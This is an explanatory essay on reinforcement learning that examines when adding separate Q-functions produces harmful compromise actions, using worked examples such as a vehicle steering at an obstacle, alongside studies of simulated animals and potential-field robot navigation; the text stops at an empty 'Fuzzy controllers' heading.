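# Compromise actions and destructive interference when conflicting value functions are added

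## Adding value functions: an obstacle with two ways round it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot arm or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many such agents learn a value function, which scores each available action by the reward likely to follow it. An agent with several aims can keep one value function per aim, but it then needs a rule for choosing a single action from the several sets of scores. The simplest rule is to add up each action's scores and take the action with the highest total.

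When the aims conflict, the action with the highest total value can be a compromise action, one that none of the value functions ranks first. It may be a sensible middle course, but it may also be a disaster. For example, if passing an obstacle on the left has the highest value for one aim and passing it on the right has the highest value for another, driving straight at it can have the highest total.

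### States, actions and Q-functions

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a toy world that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A rabbit lives on a grid of 25 squares with a piece of food and a wolf. The *state* is the information about the world that the decision depends on, here the positions of the rabbit, food and wolf. The *actions* are the moves the agent can make, here north, south, east or west. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. For the aim of eating, the reward is 1 when the rabbit finds food and −0.1 for every other step. For the aim of staying alive, it is −1 when the rabbit meets the wolf and 0.1 for every other step.

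Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The *discount*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after a delay of one step and 0.81 after two. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state.

A *Q-function* puts these together. For each state s and action a, it gives the discounted reward to expect after taking a in s and then following some stated policy π:

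Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and E is the average over whatever is left to chance. The Q-value also depends on the policy the rabbit follows after the move. Stepping close to the wolf is bad if the rabbit then lingers there but fairly harmless if it leaves at once, so the same move in the same state can have two quite different Q-values.

Each reward has a best policy, and "the" Q-function of a task usually means the Q-function of that policy. It gives each action a value equal to its immediate reward plus the discount times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states if the transition is random. An agent that has this function doesn't need to plan any further. It can take the action with the highest value in its current state, called the *greedy* choice, which is optimal as long as there is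 only one reward.

Sometimes two quite different actions score almost equally well. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) modelled people walking through a virtual room full of obstacles. Passing an obstacle on the left could be worth nearly the same as passing it on the right, and a walker might do either. Their model therefore picked actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, and produced a cloud of possible paths. In places the cloud split into separate bunches, and the real walker's path followed one of them. Each bunch is a *mode*, a separate peak in a value function or in a distribution over actions, and the obstacle lies between the peaks for left and right.

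### Why designers add

If a task consists of doing X and also doing Y, a natural reward for the whole task is the sum of the rewards for X and Y, perhaps weighted by how much each matters. This weighted sum is the *combined reward*. A value is a sum of expected rewards, so it seems that values should add too. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give the argument in three lines. Let rᵢ be the reward for aim i, mᵢ its weight, and V the value of a state, meaning the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. A prime marks a reward one step later.

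V = E[Σ mᵢrᵢ + γ Σ mᵢrᵢ′ + …]

V = Σ mᵢ E[rᵢ + γrᵢ′ + …]

V = Σ mᵢVᵢ

The steps from the first line to the last only regroup terms. Millidge and colleagues also demonstrate this on a grid with three kinds of reward, where three separately learned value functions add up to exactly the function that an ordinary learner gets from the total reward. But the agents in that demonstration always moved at random, so all the value functions described the same behaviour. The regrouping depends on this, because each E has to average over the same distribution of futures.

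If adding works, it saves a great deal of training. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that a robot with a stock of basic tasks may have to carry out any subset of them at once, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Ten tasks make 1,023 combinations. Training a policy for each is impractical, but training ten Q-functions and adding the relevant ones when needed is feasible. They tested this on a real robot arm, with one Q-function for stacking Lego blocks and another for avoiding a fixed obstacle. In ten attempts each, the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks, and the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in only three. The policy from the added Q-functions avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten.

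Ten attempts with one obstacle is a small test, and the two components were already fairly compatible because the avoidance reward also encouraged movement towards the target block. The method was a variant of Q-learning that also rewards some randomness in behaviour, which matters. Still, the summed value function completed the task, which neither skill would have done alone.

Splitting a task can also make learning easier. In the rabbit's world, a single learner faces 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states. A module for the food needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, which is 625 states, and a module for the wolf needs another 625. Simpkins and Isbell want programmers to be able to reuse each other's modules, so that someone who has written a food-finder could add somebody else's wolf-avoider.

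Russell and Zimdars (2003) described the standard architecture for this earlier, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent is made of subagents, each with its own reward and its own learning process. Every subagent reports its Q-values for all the actions to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. They see advantages in this over designs in which subagents only recommend an action. An obvious one is that the arbitrator can pick an action that no subagent ranked first. If the food module recommends north and the wolf module recommends south, the recommendations alone give the arbitrator no basis for choosing. With the full scores, it might find that east is nearly as good as north for food and nearly as good as south for safety.

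The value functions being added have to be in comparable units. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, to imitate a module written by a different programmer, and left the wolf itself unchanged. The agent that added Q-values then settled at a lower score than before.

### Minds as sums of motivations

Engineers are not the only people who add value functions. Several accounts of animal and human behaviour describe a creature as a bundle of motivations, each with its own estimate of what is worth doing, whose influences add up to a choice. (Shard theory, an informal account of how values form in people and trained networks, draws a related picture.)

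Millidge and colleagues offer their sum as a model of how animals cope with changing needs. The animal learns separate values for food, water and so on, and its current hunger or thirst sets the weights. They cite an experiment in which rats learned that one lever was paired with sweet juice and another with disgustingly salty water. When the experimenters put the rats into a state of salt deprivation for the first time, the rats went straight to the salt lever. If they had learned only a single value for that lever, they should have kept avoiding it until they tasted the salt again. With separate values, only a weight has to change. The neural evidence is weaker. In a test they call preliminary, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that the responses of 7 depended on the type of reward as well as its worth.

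Zhang and colleagues modeled how each of 25 people walked through a virtual room by adding Q-functions for following a path, collecting targets and avoiding obstacles. They estimated a reward and a discount for each of the three. When people had to do all three tasks together, the model's predicted heading was off by about 28 degrees on average, compared with about 51 degrees for a standard method without modules. This is decent evidence that the sum describes how people walk, though 28 degrees is still more than the 22.5 degrees between the model's 16 compass directions.

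In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent does better with separate value functions that are added together. Their simulated agent had four bodily needs, whose levels fell steadily, and four resources in different parts of a grid. One version learned from a single reward that combined all the needs. The other had a Q-learner for each need and took the action with the highest summed value. The version with separate learners needed almost no deliberately random exploration, because acting on the strongest need took it to places it would not have gone for the others. It also coped better when the experimenters fixed one internal variable at a level the agent had never experienced. A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*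 (2023), reports that the modular design also held up well as the number of conflicting needs grew, and suggests that this may be why people have long described themselves as having several selves. These simulations don't show that brains use this design, but they are evidence against the idea that adding conflicting values is simply a mistake.

### The vehicle and the obstacle

This invented example is small enough to work out by hand. A vehicle is three steps from an obstacle. At each step it can swerve left, go straight or swerve right. Going straight brings it one step closer, or causes a crash if it is only one step away. A successful swerve takes it past the obstacle on that side, and a failed swerve causes a crash. Late swerves are riskier because the probability of success falls from 1.0 at distance 3 to 0.8 at distance 2 and 0.5 at distance 1. The run ends when the vehicle passes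 the obstacle or crashes. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

The vehicle has two *components*, meaning two Q-functions, each with its own reward and its own best policy. Component L has a reward of 1 for passing the obstacle on the left, and component R has a reward of 1 for passing it on the right. Every other outcome, including a crash, earns 0. With equal weights, the combined reward is 1 for passing on either side, which an agent should be able to do from three steps away.

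For L, swerving left now is certain to succeed and earns 1 immediately, so its value is 1.0. Swerving right takes the vehicle past on the wrong side, which is worth 0 to L. The value of going straight depends on what happens next, and L's Q-function assumes L's best policy from there on. At distance 2, that policy can swerve left with a 0.8 chance of success, which is worth 0.8, or go straight once more and swerve at the last moment, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Swerving at distance 2 is better, so going straight from distance 3 is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

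R is the mirror image, and the sums follow.

| First action | Component L | Component R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Go straight | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Swerve right | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each component ranks a different swerve first, going straight second, and the other swerve last. Adding their values makes going straight the greedy choice by a wide margin, so the vehicle drives on towards the obstacle.

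The two components use the same units, so this is not the problem that the rabbit had with its oversized wolf. There is also no learning error, because each number in the table is exactly right for its own component. The result does depend on the discount factor, and the sum favours driving on only when that factor is above 0.625. At 0.5, the setting Dulberg and colleagues used for their agents, going straight would be worth only 0.4 to each component and 0.8 in total, so the vehicle would swerve immediately.

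The vehicle's choice looks like a mistake because it gives up a certain swerve now for an uncertain one later, though the fact that no component ranks it first doesn't prove it wrong. East wasn't any component's top-ranked action for the rabbit either, and keeping both sides open could in principle be worth a small delay. To call the vehicle's choice bad, we need a standard that doesn't also rule out good compromises.

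The total of 1.44 is impossible, because the vehicle can earn at most 1, for getting past once. Haarnoja and colleagues say that adding Q-functions "does not generally give the Q-function for the combined task", and that ordinary reinforcement learning offers no guarantee about how far off the sum will be. The three-line argument for adding is sound and both columns of the table are correct, so one of the argument's conditions must not hold here.

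If the choice is a mistake, a designer could try to prevent it by adding some randomness to the components' behaviour, by following the single highest score instead of the sum, or by estimating how badly the components will disagree later and subtracting that from the total. Each of these methods affects worthwhile compromises as well as mistaken ones.

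## Good compromises and destructive interference

Whether an action is a compromise depends only on how the components rank the actions at one moment. Suppose an agent combines n components, with Q-functions Q₁ to Qₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ. The *summed value* of action a in state s is

S(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

and the agent takes the action with the highest S. That action is a *compromise action* if every component gives some other action a strictly higher value. An action that ties for first place in even one component doesn't count.

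Harm is a matter of the reward that the agent collects over the whole run. Let J(π) be the discounted combined reward to expect from the starting state under policy π. Write π_S for the policy of always taking the action with the highest sum, and πᵢ for component i's own best policy. *Destructive interference* occurs if

J(π_S) < J(πᵢ) for at least one i

which means that the agent would have earned more by following one component throughout and ignoring the rest.

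The vehicle from the previous section meets both definitions. After it goes straight at distance 3, the sum favours going straight again at distance 2 (2 × 0.45 = 0.9, against 0.8). At distance 1 the only alternative to swerving is a certain crash, so the vehicle swerves, with a 0.5 chance of success. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. Component L's policy, which swerves left at once, earns 1.0.

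A compromise action can also be sensible. Suppose someone cares equally about food and quiet when choosing a café. One café scores 10 for food and 0 for quiet, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 7 for both. The third café isn't the best for either food or quiet, but it has the highest total, with 14 points against 10 for each of the others.

Destructive interference can also happen without any compromise action. Suppose a hungry and thirsty animal has time for one trip before dark. In a thicket it can eat juicy leaves, worth 1.0 to its hunger component and 0.3 to its thirst component. A meadow has berries worth 0.8 to hunger alone and a spring worth 1.0 to thirst alone, but they are too far apart to visit both. Ignoring discounts, the meadow is worth 0.8 to hunger and 1.0 to thirst, for a sum of 1.8, while the thicket's sum is 1.3. The animal therefore goes to the meadow, where it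 drinks because 1.0 is more than 0.8, and gets 1.0 in total. Both choices have the highest value for the thirst component. If the animal had followed the hunger component's policy, it would have gone to the thicket and got 1.3.

Avoiding destructive interference is a fairly low standard, since an agent can do better than each component would alone and still fall well short of the best possible policy. But a designer can check whether an agent meets this standard. Running each component by itself and adding up the rewards is usually feasible, while finding the best policy for the combined reward may be too hard.

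### What counts as endorsing an action

Driving straight on has a value of 0.72 under each of the vehicle's components, L and R, which is 72% of the value of that component's highest-valued action. If endorsing an action means giving it most of the best available value, going straight is the only action that both components endorse. Neither endorses it if endorsing an action means ranking it first.

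Endorsement could also mean that the component would take an action with non-negligible probability. Suppose each component chose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), where the *temperature* α sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, L would go straight about 6% of the time and swerve right about 0.004% of the time. At 0.05, the probability of going straight drops below 0.4%. Whether such a probability is negligible depends on the consequences of going straight.

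These readings also differ in what happens when we shift or rescale L's values. If we add 10 to all of them, L's ranking and probabilities stay the same, but going straight now has 97% of the best value and even the wrong swerve has 91%. If we instead multiply them by 10, the ranking and percentages stay the same, but at the same temperature L would practically never go straight. Only the ranking stays the same in both cases, which is a good reason to define compromise actions by it. The drawback is that this definition does not distinguish an action that every component rates just below its best action from one that every component rates as barely acceptable.

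### The one-step argument

The café was a choice with no later steps. For choices like that, a short argument with four premises shows that the action with the highest sum can't be a mistake.

1. Nothing that the agent does afterwards affects the rewards, so the right value for component i to give action a is just the expected reward E[rᵢ] from taking a.
2. Every component's values are exact.
3. The combined reward, w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, is the right standard.
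4. The agent takes the action with the highest summed value.

The first two premises give

S(s, a) = w₁E[r₁] + … + wₙE[rₙ] = E[w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ]

The second equality holds even if the rewards are correlated, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. So the action with the highest sum also has the highest expected combined reward. By premise 3, that makes it the right action, and by premise 4 the agent takes it. No component's favourite action has a higher expected combined reward, which rules out destructive interference, though the chosen action can still turn out badly by chance.

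At distance 1, the vehicle faces a one-step choice. Swerving to either side has a sum of 0.5 and crashing has 0, so choosing the action with the highest sum avoids the crash. The problem arose in the two steps before this.

If adding values does harm, then, at least one premise must be false:

- Premise 4 fails if the agent averages the components' favourite actions instead of adding their values. The average of a left swerve and a right swerve is straight ahead.
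- Premise 2 fails if the learned values have the wrong shape, for example one broad hump where the true values have two peaks with a dip between them.
- Premise 1 fails for the vehicle at distance 3 and for the animal choosing the meadow, whose components misjudge the later steps.
- Premise 3 fails if the scales aren't comparable, as with the rabbit whose wolf module used rewards ten times larger.
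- Premise 3 also fails if a sum was the wrong goal to begin with. An animal that needs both food and water will die with a large surplus of food and no water, but in a sum the surplus can make up for the thirst.

The argument is almost trivial, but it means that "the agent compromised" never fully explains a bad action. Anyone who blames compromise still has to find which of the argument's premises failed.

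### Jackson's three drugs

A harder test for the argument is a case where the agent knows that the action with the highest sum isn't the best one available. The philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, described a doctor, Jill, who has to treat her patient John for a minor skin complaint. She has three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

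We can treat the two possibilities as components with a weight of 0.5 each. We'll use invented values of 100 for a complete cure, 90 for relief and −1,000 for death.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

Drug A is a compromise action, and Jill knows for certain that one of the other drugs would be better for John. She should obviously still prescribe A. On Jackson's view, this is because what she ought to do depends on the probabilities she has rather than on which drug would actually be best. The one-step argument gives the same answer, since all four of its premises hold here with expected value as the standard. Being second best on every hypothesis is therefore no objection to drug A.

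That doesn't make the standard easy to apply. The philosopher Fred Feldman, who discusses the same case, argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical won't solve the problem by switching to expected utility.

The vehicle's table looked much like Jill's, with the middle option second for both components. But Jill gets the 90 whichever hypothesis is true, while the vehicle can't collect 0.72 from both components, because it would have to swerve left at the next step for one and right for the other.

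### Two problems with similar names

In Jill's case we valued each outcome and then averaged the values. Averaging the outcomes first and then valuing the average can give a different answer. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting errors *value function interference*. Their agents receive a vector of rewards, with one number per objective, and learn the average vector that follows each action. A utility function then turns that average into a single score.

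In one example, each result consists of three numbers, and its utility is twice the first number minus the product of the other two. The first action yields either (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), with equal probability. Both have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. The second action always yields (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 16 − 9 = 7, so the first action is better. But the average of the first action's two results is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so an agent that stores only the average will choose the second action. When Vamplew and colleagues trained agents on this problem with learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one of the runs settled on the second action.

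This can't happen with a weighted sum, because the weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues note that the interference they describe doesn't affect the choice of the best action when the utility is linear. Destructive interference, by contrast, occurs in agents that use a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues' agent also learns differently. It chooses its next action by the overall utility and updates every objective's value based on that choice, so all the values describe one shared policy, whereas the vehicle's two components each assume a policy of their own.

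Gradient conflict is a problem in training, whereas destructive interference concerns how an agent chooses actions with the values it already has. When a neural network learns several tasks at once, each task has a gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the network's parameters would improve performance on that task. If the gradients of two tasks point in roughly opposite directions, a step that helps one task hurts the other, which can slow or spoil learning. Destructive interference can occur without gradient conflict, as it does in the vehicle, which has no network and no training. Conversely, two tasks' gradients could conflict for most of a network's training and still leave it with a policy that picks good actions.

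### How much simulated animals gain from compromise

If good compromises were rare or barely useful, a designer could avoid the harmful cases by forbidding compromise. Researchers who simulate animals have measured roughly how much benefit this would lose.

Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, built a simulated world in which an animal has to find food and water, avoid predators and hazards, keep itself clean and mate. He scored different mechanisms for choosing actions by the animal's genetic fitness, over 6,600 runs each in four versions of the world. In most of the mechanisms, one need wins and takes control. Tyrrell thought this wasteful, and compared it to a prime minister who hears every minister, decides which department has the most at stake, and picks the policy that suits that department best. A better prime minister would let every minister comment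 on every policy. The chosen action might then be what Tyrrell calls a "compromise candidate", which is moderately good for several needs and the best for none.

In his example, an animal is near a hazard and there is food to the west. The animal would run south, directly away from the hazard, if only the hazard counted, but when hunger counts too it goes west, which is safe enough and brings it closer to the food. Going west is probably not a compromise action by the definition above, because hunger alone would rank it first. The example still shows what an agent loses by ignoring all but its most urgent need.

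The best mechanism in Tyrrell's tests was his extension of a design by Rosenblatt and Payton, which passes the preferences of all the needs down to the individual actions. It averaged 8.31, compared with 6.23 for a model in which the strongest drive takes over, 2.71 for a model based on the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's ideas, and 0.25 for a network designed by Pattie Maes. Tyrrell also built a version of the winning mechanism that passes on only the strongest preference at each level.

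| Version of the world | Strongest preference only | Preferences combined |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.69 | 8.09 |
| First variant | 3.48 | 3.61 |
| Second variant | 6.48 | 8.16 |
| Third variant | 7.79 | 13.38 |
| Average | 6.11 | 8.31 |

Combining preferences brought a 72% gain in the third variant but almost none in the first, where the difference is about the size of the sampling error. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of compromise, because the simplified version left out preferences against an action and used a different rule for ranking the needs.

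A bigger problem for adding values is that Tyrrell's first attempt at the winning design used plain addition, and its fitness was always zero. The animal did not tend to prefer eating to walking towards food. Walking also received support from too many sources. A step west might take the animal towards visible food, remembered food and unexplored territory, and the sum counted all three even though they served the same hunger. An animal that eats the food in front of it has little use for the remembered food. Premise 3 of the one-step argument was false here, because total support was not a good measure of what the animal needed. Tyrrell's final rule relies mainly on the strongest preference for an action and the strongest preference against it, and gives the others a small weight. He also added penalties for options whose benefits were distant or uncertain.

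In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson disputed that the winning design had to be fully parallel, reporting that a hierarchical system outperformed fully parallel ones in Tyrrell's simulated world.

Frederick Crabbe (2005), in *On Compromise Strategies for Action Selection with Proscriptive Goals*, tried to measure the benefit of compromise more directly. In earlier work he had given an agent two targets, either of which might vanish before the agent arrived. The best possible compromise strategy did only slightly better than the best strategy that went for one target at a time. In the 2005 paper he replaced one target with a danger, because avoiding something seems to leave more room for compromise than reaching something. An agent avoiding a predator, for example, can go almost anywhere else.

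The agent moves one unit per time step in any direction. Reaching the target is worth 100 and a strike from the danger is worth −100. At each step the target stays with a probability of at least 0.95 and the danger with a probability of at least 0.5. Crabbe used four rules for how the risk of a strike falls with distance, and in three of them the risk reaches zero at 20 units. He then computed a close approximation to the optimal policy for the whole problem and compared it with simpler strategies from 200 starting points.

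The "max goal" strategy heads for the target until it enters the danger zone, then runs directly away from the danger until it is out, so it zigzags along the edge. The optimal policy beat it by 29.6% on average. The "skirt" strategy is mostly the same, but it walks along the edge of the zone until the way to the target is clear. The optimal policy beat it by 0.1%, and by only 0.2% from starting points on the far side of the danger, where the agent had to get round it.

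The gap is small even though "skirt" takes no compromise actions by the definition above, since every step along the edge is as good as any other safe step for avoiding danger. It uses the target only to break ties between equally safe moves, and this is enough to get nearly all of the benefit of considering both aims. True compromises also occurred in unexpected places. In many of the scenarios, the optimal agent just fled once inside the danger zone but compromised outside it, setting off early on a path around the danger at a distance where most designs would have ignored the danger.

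These percentages come from an optimal policy for the combined task, so they are the upper limit on what any method of compromising could gain in this world. An agent that adds separately learned Q-functions could easily gain less.

Crabbe explains the result by the size of the actions. When each action is a small movement, the best compromise is usually only a slightly different direction from the one a simpler strategy would take, so it can't make much difference. Compromise can matter more when an agent chooses between destinations. Suppose an agent needs food and water. One place has a rich source of food and another has a rich source of water, each worth 10, and travelling to both subtracts 15. A nearby place has poorer sources of both, worth 6 each, and travelling there subtracts 3. Going to the nearby place yields 12 − 3 = 9, while visiting both rich sources yields 20 − 15 = 5. If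 travelling to either rich source alone subtracts only 5, an agent that needed just food or just water would go to the rich source instead, since 10 − 5 is more than 6 − 3.

Crabbe hypothesized that compromise becomes more useful as the choices become more abstract, from muscle movements up to whole errands, and he proposed to test this on a scenario of this kind. If he is right, a robot that can only adjust its steering has little to gain from compromise, so a designer could forbid it with almost no loss.

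## When a sum peaks between two preferences

In a choice with no later steps, an agent that adds exact values picks the middle action only when that action has the highest total value. But learned values are rarely exact, and some controllers average actions instead of adding values, so they can pick the middle action by mistake. Knowing when a correct sum peaks there helps explain these mistakes.

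### Three actions

Suppose the actions are left, middle and right. One component scores them (1, x, 0) and the other (0, x, 1). With equal weights the totals are 1, 2x and 1, so the middle has the highest total exactly when x is greater than 1/2. The vehicle's 0.72 and the café's 7 out of 10 are both above 1/2.

More generally, if the scores are (h, m, l) and (l, m, h), the middle action wins when 2m > h + l, meaning its score in each component is more than halfway from the worst score to the best. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change this.

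Unequal weights make it harder for the middle action to have the highest total. If the first component has weight w and the second 1 − w, the totals are w, x and 1 − w, so x must exceed the larger weight. The vehicle goes straight at distance 3 unless one component has more than 72% of the weight. With an 80:20 split, it would swerve at once.

A compromise action can win more easily when there are more components. Suppose each of n components scores its own favourite action 1, the other components' favourites 0, and a shared fallback x. The fallback wins when x is greater than 1/n, so with ten components it needs a score of only 0.11 from each to beat all ten favourites. If the scores are exact, this is the right choice. But if the true score is 0.09 and every component overestimates it by 0.02, the fallback wins by mistake, because shared errors also add up.

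### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so each component's scores form a curve. The simplest curve with a peak is a quadratic:

Qᵢ(a) = cᵢ − kᵢ(a − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the component's favourite action, cᵢ is the value of that action, and kᵢ sets how quickly the value falls on either side. The slope of the weighted sum of two such curves is

−2w₁k₁(a − a₁) − 2w₂k₂(a − a₂)

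which is zero at

a* = (w₁k₁a₁ + w₂k₂a₂) / (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂)

The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the only peak. The sum of two quadratics therefore peaks at a weighted mean of the two favourites, however far apart they are. The heights c₁ and c₂ don't affect where the peak is, but the steepness k multiplies each component's weight. If the weights are equal but the first component's curve is three times as steep, the peak lies three quarters of the way from the second component's favourite to the first's.

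When the true values are quadratic, the peak of the sum is a good compromise. With favourites at −1 and +1 and both k's equal to 1, choosing either favourite lowers the other component's value by 4. Choosing 0 lowers each component's value by 1, for a total loss of 2.

A bell-shaped curve gives a different answer because it flattens out far from its peak. Once an action is bad enough for a component, making it worse costs little more. Take two equal bell curves of width s, centred at d and −d:

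B(a) = exp(−(a − d)²/2s²) + exp(−(a + d)²/2s²)

By symmetry the slope at 0 is zero, so the middle is either a peak or a dip. The second derivative tells us which:

B″(0) = (2/s²)(d²/s² − 1) exp(−d²/2s²)

It is negative when d is less than s, which makes the middle a peak, and positive when d is greater than s, which makes it a dip. It is zero when d equals s, so for that case we need the full condition for zero slope:

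a = d tanh(ad/s²)

The tanh curve is S-shaped and steepest at 0, where the slope of the right-hand side is d²/s². If that slope is at most 1, the right-hand side is closer to zero than a is for every nonzero a, so the only solution is a = 0 and the sum has one central peak. If the slope is greater than 1, there are two more solutions, one on each side of 0, and these are the two peaks.

For example, let s be 10 degrees. If the two favourites are 8 degrees to either side of straight ahead, the sum has a single peak straight ahead. If they are 15 degrees to either side, the sum has peaks at about 14.6 degrees on either side, where the total is 1.01, compared with 0.65 straight ahead. Steering at 14.6 degrees is strictly a compromise action, since neither component ranks it first. When actions vary continuously, almost any sum peaks at a compromise action in this sense, so the action's distance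 from the nearest favourite matters more than the label.

Unequal weights also affect the two cases differently. With favourites at 8 degrees, the peak moves smoothly as the weights change, reaching about 6.3 degrees right when the right-hand component has three quarters of the weight. With favourites at 15 degrees, the higher peak is on the side of the component with more weight, so a tiny change in weights near 50:50 can make the best action jump about 29 degrees to the other side. The lower peak disappears when the weights reach about 4 to 1, or about 73 to 1 with favourites at 20 degrees.

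### Learned functions with only one peak

Suppose a robot has five steering options and an obstacle directly ahead. A gentle left or right turn avoids the obstacle, going straight causes a crash, and a hard turn takes the robot off the road. Component L gets 70 points for passing on the left, and component R gets 70 for passing on the right. Each gets zero for every other outcome.

Suppose each component can only learn a quadratic. We number the options a from −2 (hard left) to 2 (hard right) and fit each quadratic by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. The best fits are 24 − 7a − 5a² for L and 24 + 7a − 5a² for R.

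| Steering | Exact L | Exact R | Exact sum | Fitted L | Fitted R | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | −10 | 8 |
| Gentle left | 70 | 0 | 70 | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Gentle right | 0 | 70 | 70 | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| Hard right | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 18 | 8 |

Each fitted component would steer correctly by itself, because it gives its highest score to a turn that avoids the obstacle. But when we add the components, the robot drives into the obstacle. A designer who tested them separately would miss the problem. A component acting alone only needs to score a good action highest, but the sum also depends on its scores for every other action, including ones it would never choose.

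Training one quadratic on the combined reward wouldn't help. The least-squares fit to a sum is the sum of the separate fits, so the best quadratic fit to the exact sum is still the last column of the table. More data wouldn't help either, because these are already the best fits to exact values for all five options, and a quadratic can't have two peaks with a dip between them.

Some learning methods have this restriction. In normalized advantage functions (NAF), the Q-function is quadratic in the action. This makes the best action easy to calculate, but Haarnoja and colleagues point out that it also means NAF can't represent solutions with several modes. Their own method, which they compared with NAF in experiments that included robot pushing, learns a Q-function without this restriction and trains a second network to sample actions from it.

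### Averaging commands

Some controllers receive even less information than a fitted quadratic provides. Each component sends only its highest-valued action as a command, and the controller takes a weighted average of the commands. By the formula for a*, this gives the same result as adding equally steep quadratics. If the true values have some other shape, the average can be an action that every component scores very low.

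Saffiotti (1997), in *The uses of fuzzy logic in autonomous robot navigation*, calls this combining decisions instead of preferences, much the same distinction that Russell and Zimdars drew between recommended actions and full scores. Like Tyrrell, he sees a drawback in giving one component complete control. An obstacle-avoidance component may then pass an obstacle on an arbitrary side, even when one side is much better for getting back to the path.

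#### Force fields

In the 1980s, a popular way of combining components was to treat them as forces. Khatib's *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986) gave the goal an attractive force and each obstacle a repulsive one. The forces come from an artificial landscape whose lowest point is at the goal. Each obstacle adds a hill that rises to infinity at the obstacle's surface and disappears beyond a set distance. The robot moves downhill. Khatib used this method to steer a robot arm around moving obstacles in real time.

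The landscape is a sum of scores for positions, turned upside down. But the robot only uses the slope where it is, so at each moment it adds one arrow for the goal and one for each nearby obstacle. If an obstacle is directly between the robot and the goal, the goal's arrow points forwards and the obstacle's arrow points backwards. Neither points sideways, even though the robot could pass on either side. The robot slows and stops where the two arrows cancel.

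This balance is unstable with a small round obstacle, where a slight push to one side sends the robot around, but it can be stable with a wide wall or a U-shaped obstacle. Khatib acknowledged that in cluttered surroundings the robot might settle at a low point before reaching its goal. He addressed this by having a separate planner supply intermediate goals.

In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) reported using calculated forces to steer a real 125 kg robot at up to 0.8 metres per second. Their system divided the floor into 10 by 10 cm cells and stored a confidence value for whether each cell contained an obstacle. Each occupied cell repelled the robot with a force proportional to that value and inversely proportional to the square of the cell's distance from the robot. The target attracted the robot with a constant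 force, and the robot steered in the direction of the sum of these forces.

They listed four problems that they considered inherent to the method:

- The robot gets trapped in dead ends.
- It may refuse to pass between closely spaced obstacles.
- It can start to oscillate when it travels alongside an obstacle.
- It oscillates even more in narrow corridors.

In the second problem, the reverse of driving into an obstacle, the middle is the right choice but the summed forces steer the robot away from it. Suppose a robot approaches the centre of a doorway. The sideways forces from the two doorposts cancel, but the backward forces add up. If each post is a point at distance b from the centre and repels the robot with force c/r² at distance r, the backward push peaks at about 0.77c/b². The robot gets through only if the target pulls harder than that. Halving the width of the doorway quadruples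 this peak, even if the robot would still fit through easily.

The oscillations have a different cause. The robot takes time to react, so it overshoots and then corrects itself. In one test, a wall jutted into a corridor. The robot adjusted its path smoothly when the corridor was wide, but when it was narrow, the robot swung from side to side and eventually hit the wall. Koren and Borenstein had switched off the robot's sensors and entered the obstacles by hand, so noisy sensor readings didn't cause the swinging. Their equations show that oscillation becomes more likely with higher speed, a slower steering motor and longer gaps between updates. They add that simulations and slow robots can hide the problem.

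Koren and Borenstein gave up force fields altogether and report that a new method, the vector field histogram, ran smoothly on the same hardware with the same update rate. Lag alone therefore can't explain the oscillation, though other methods of adding preferences might not oscillate.

#### Fuzzy controllers

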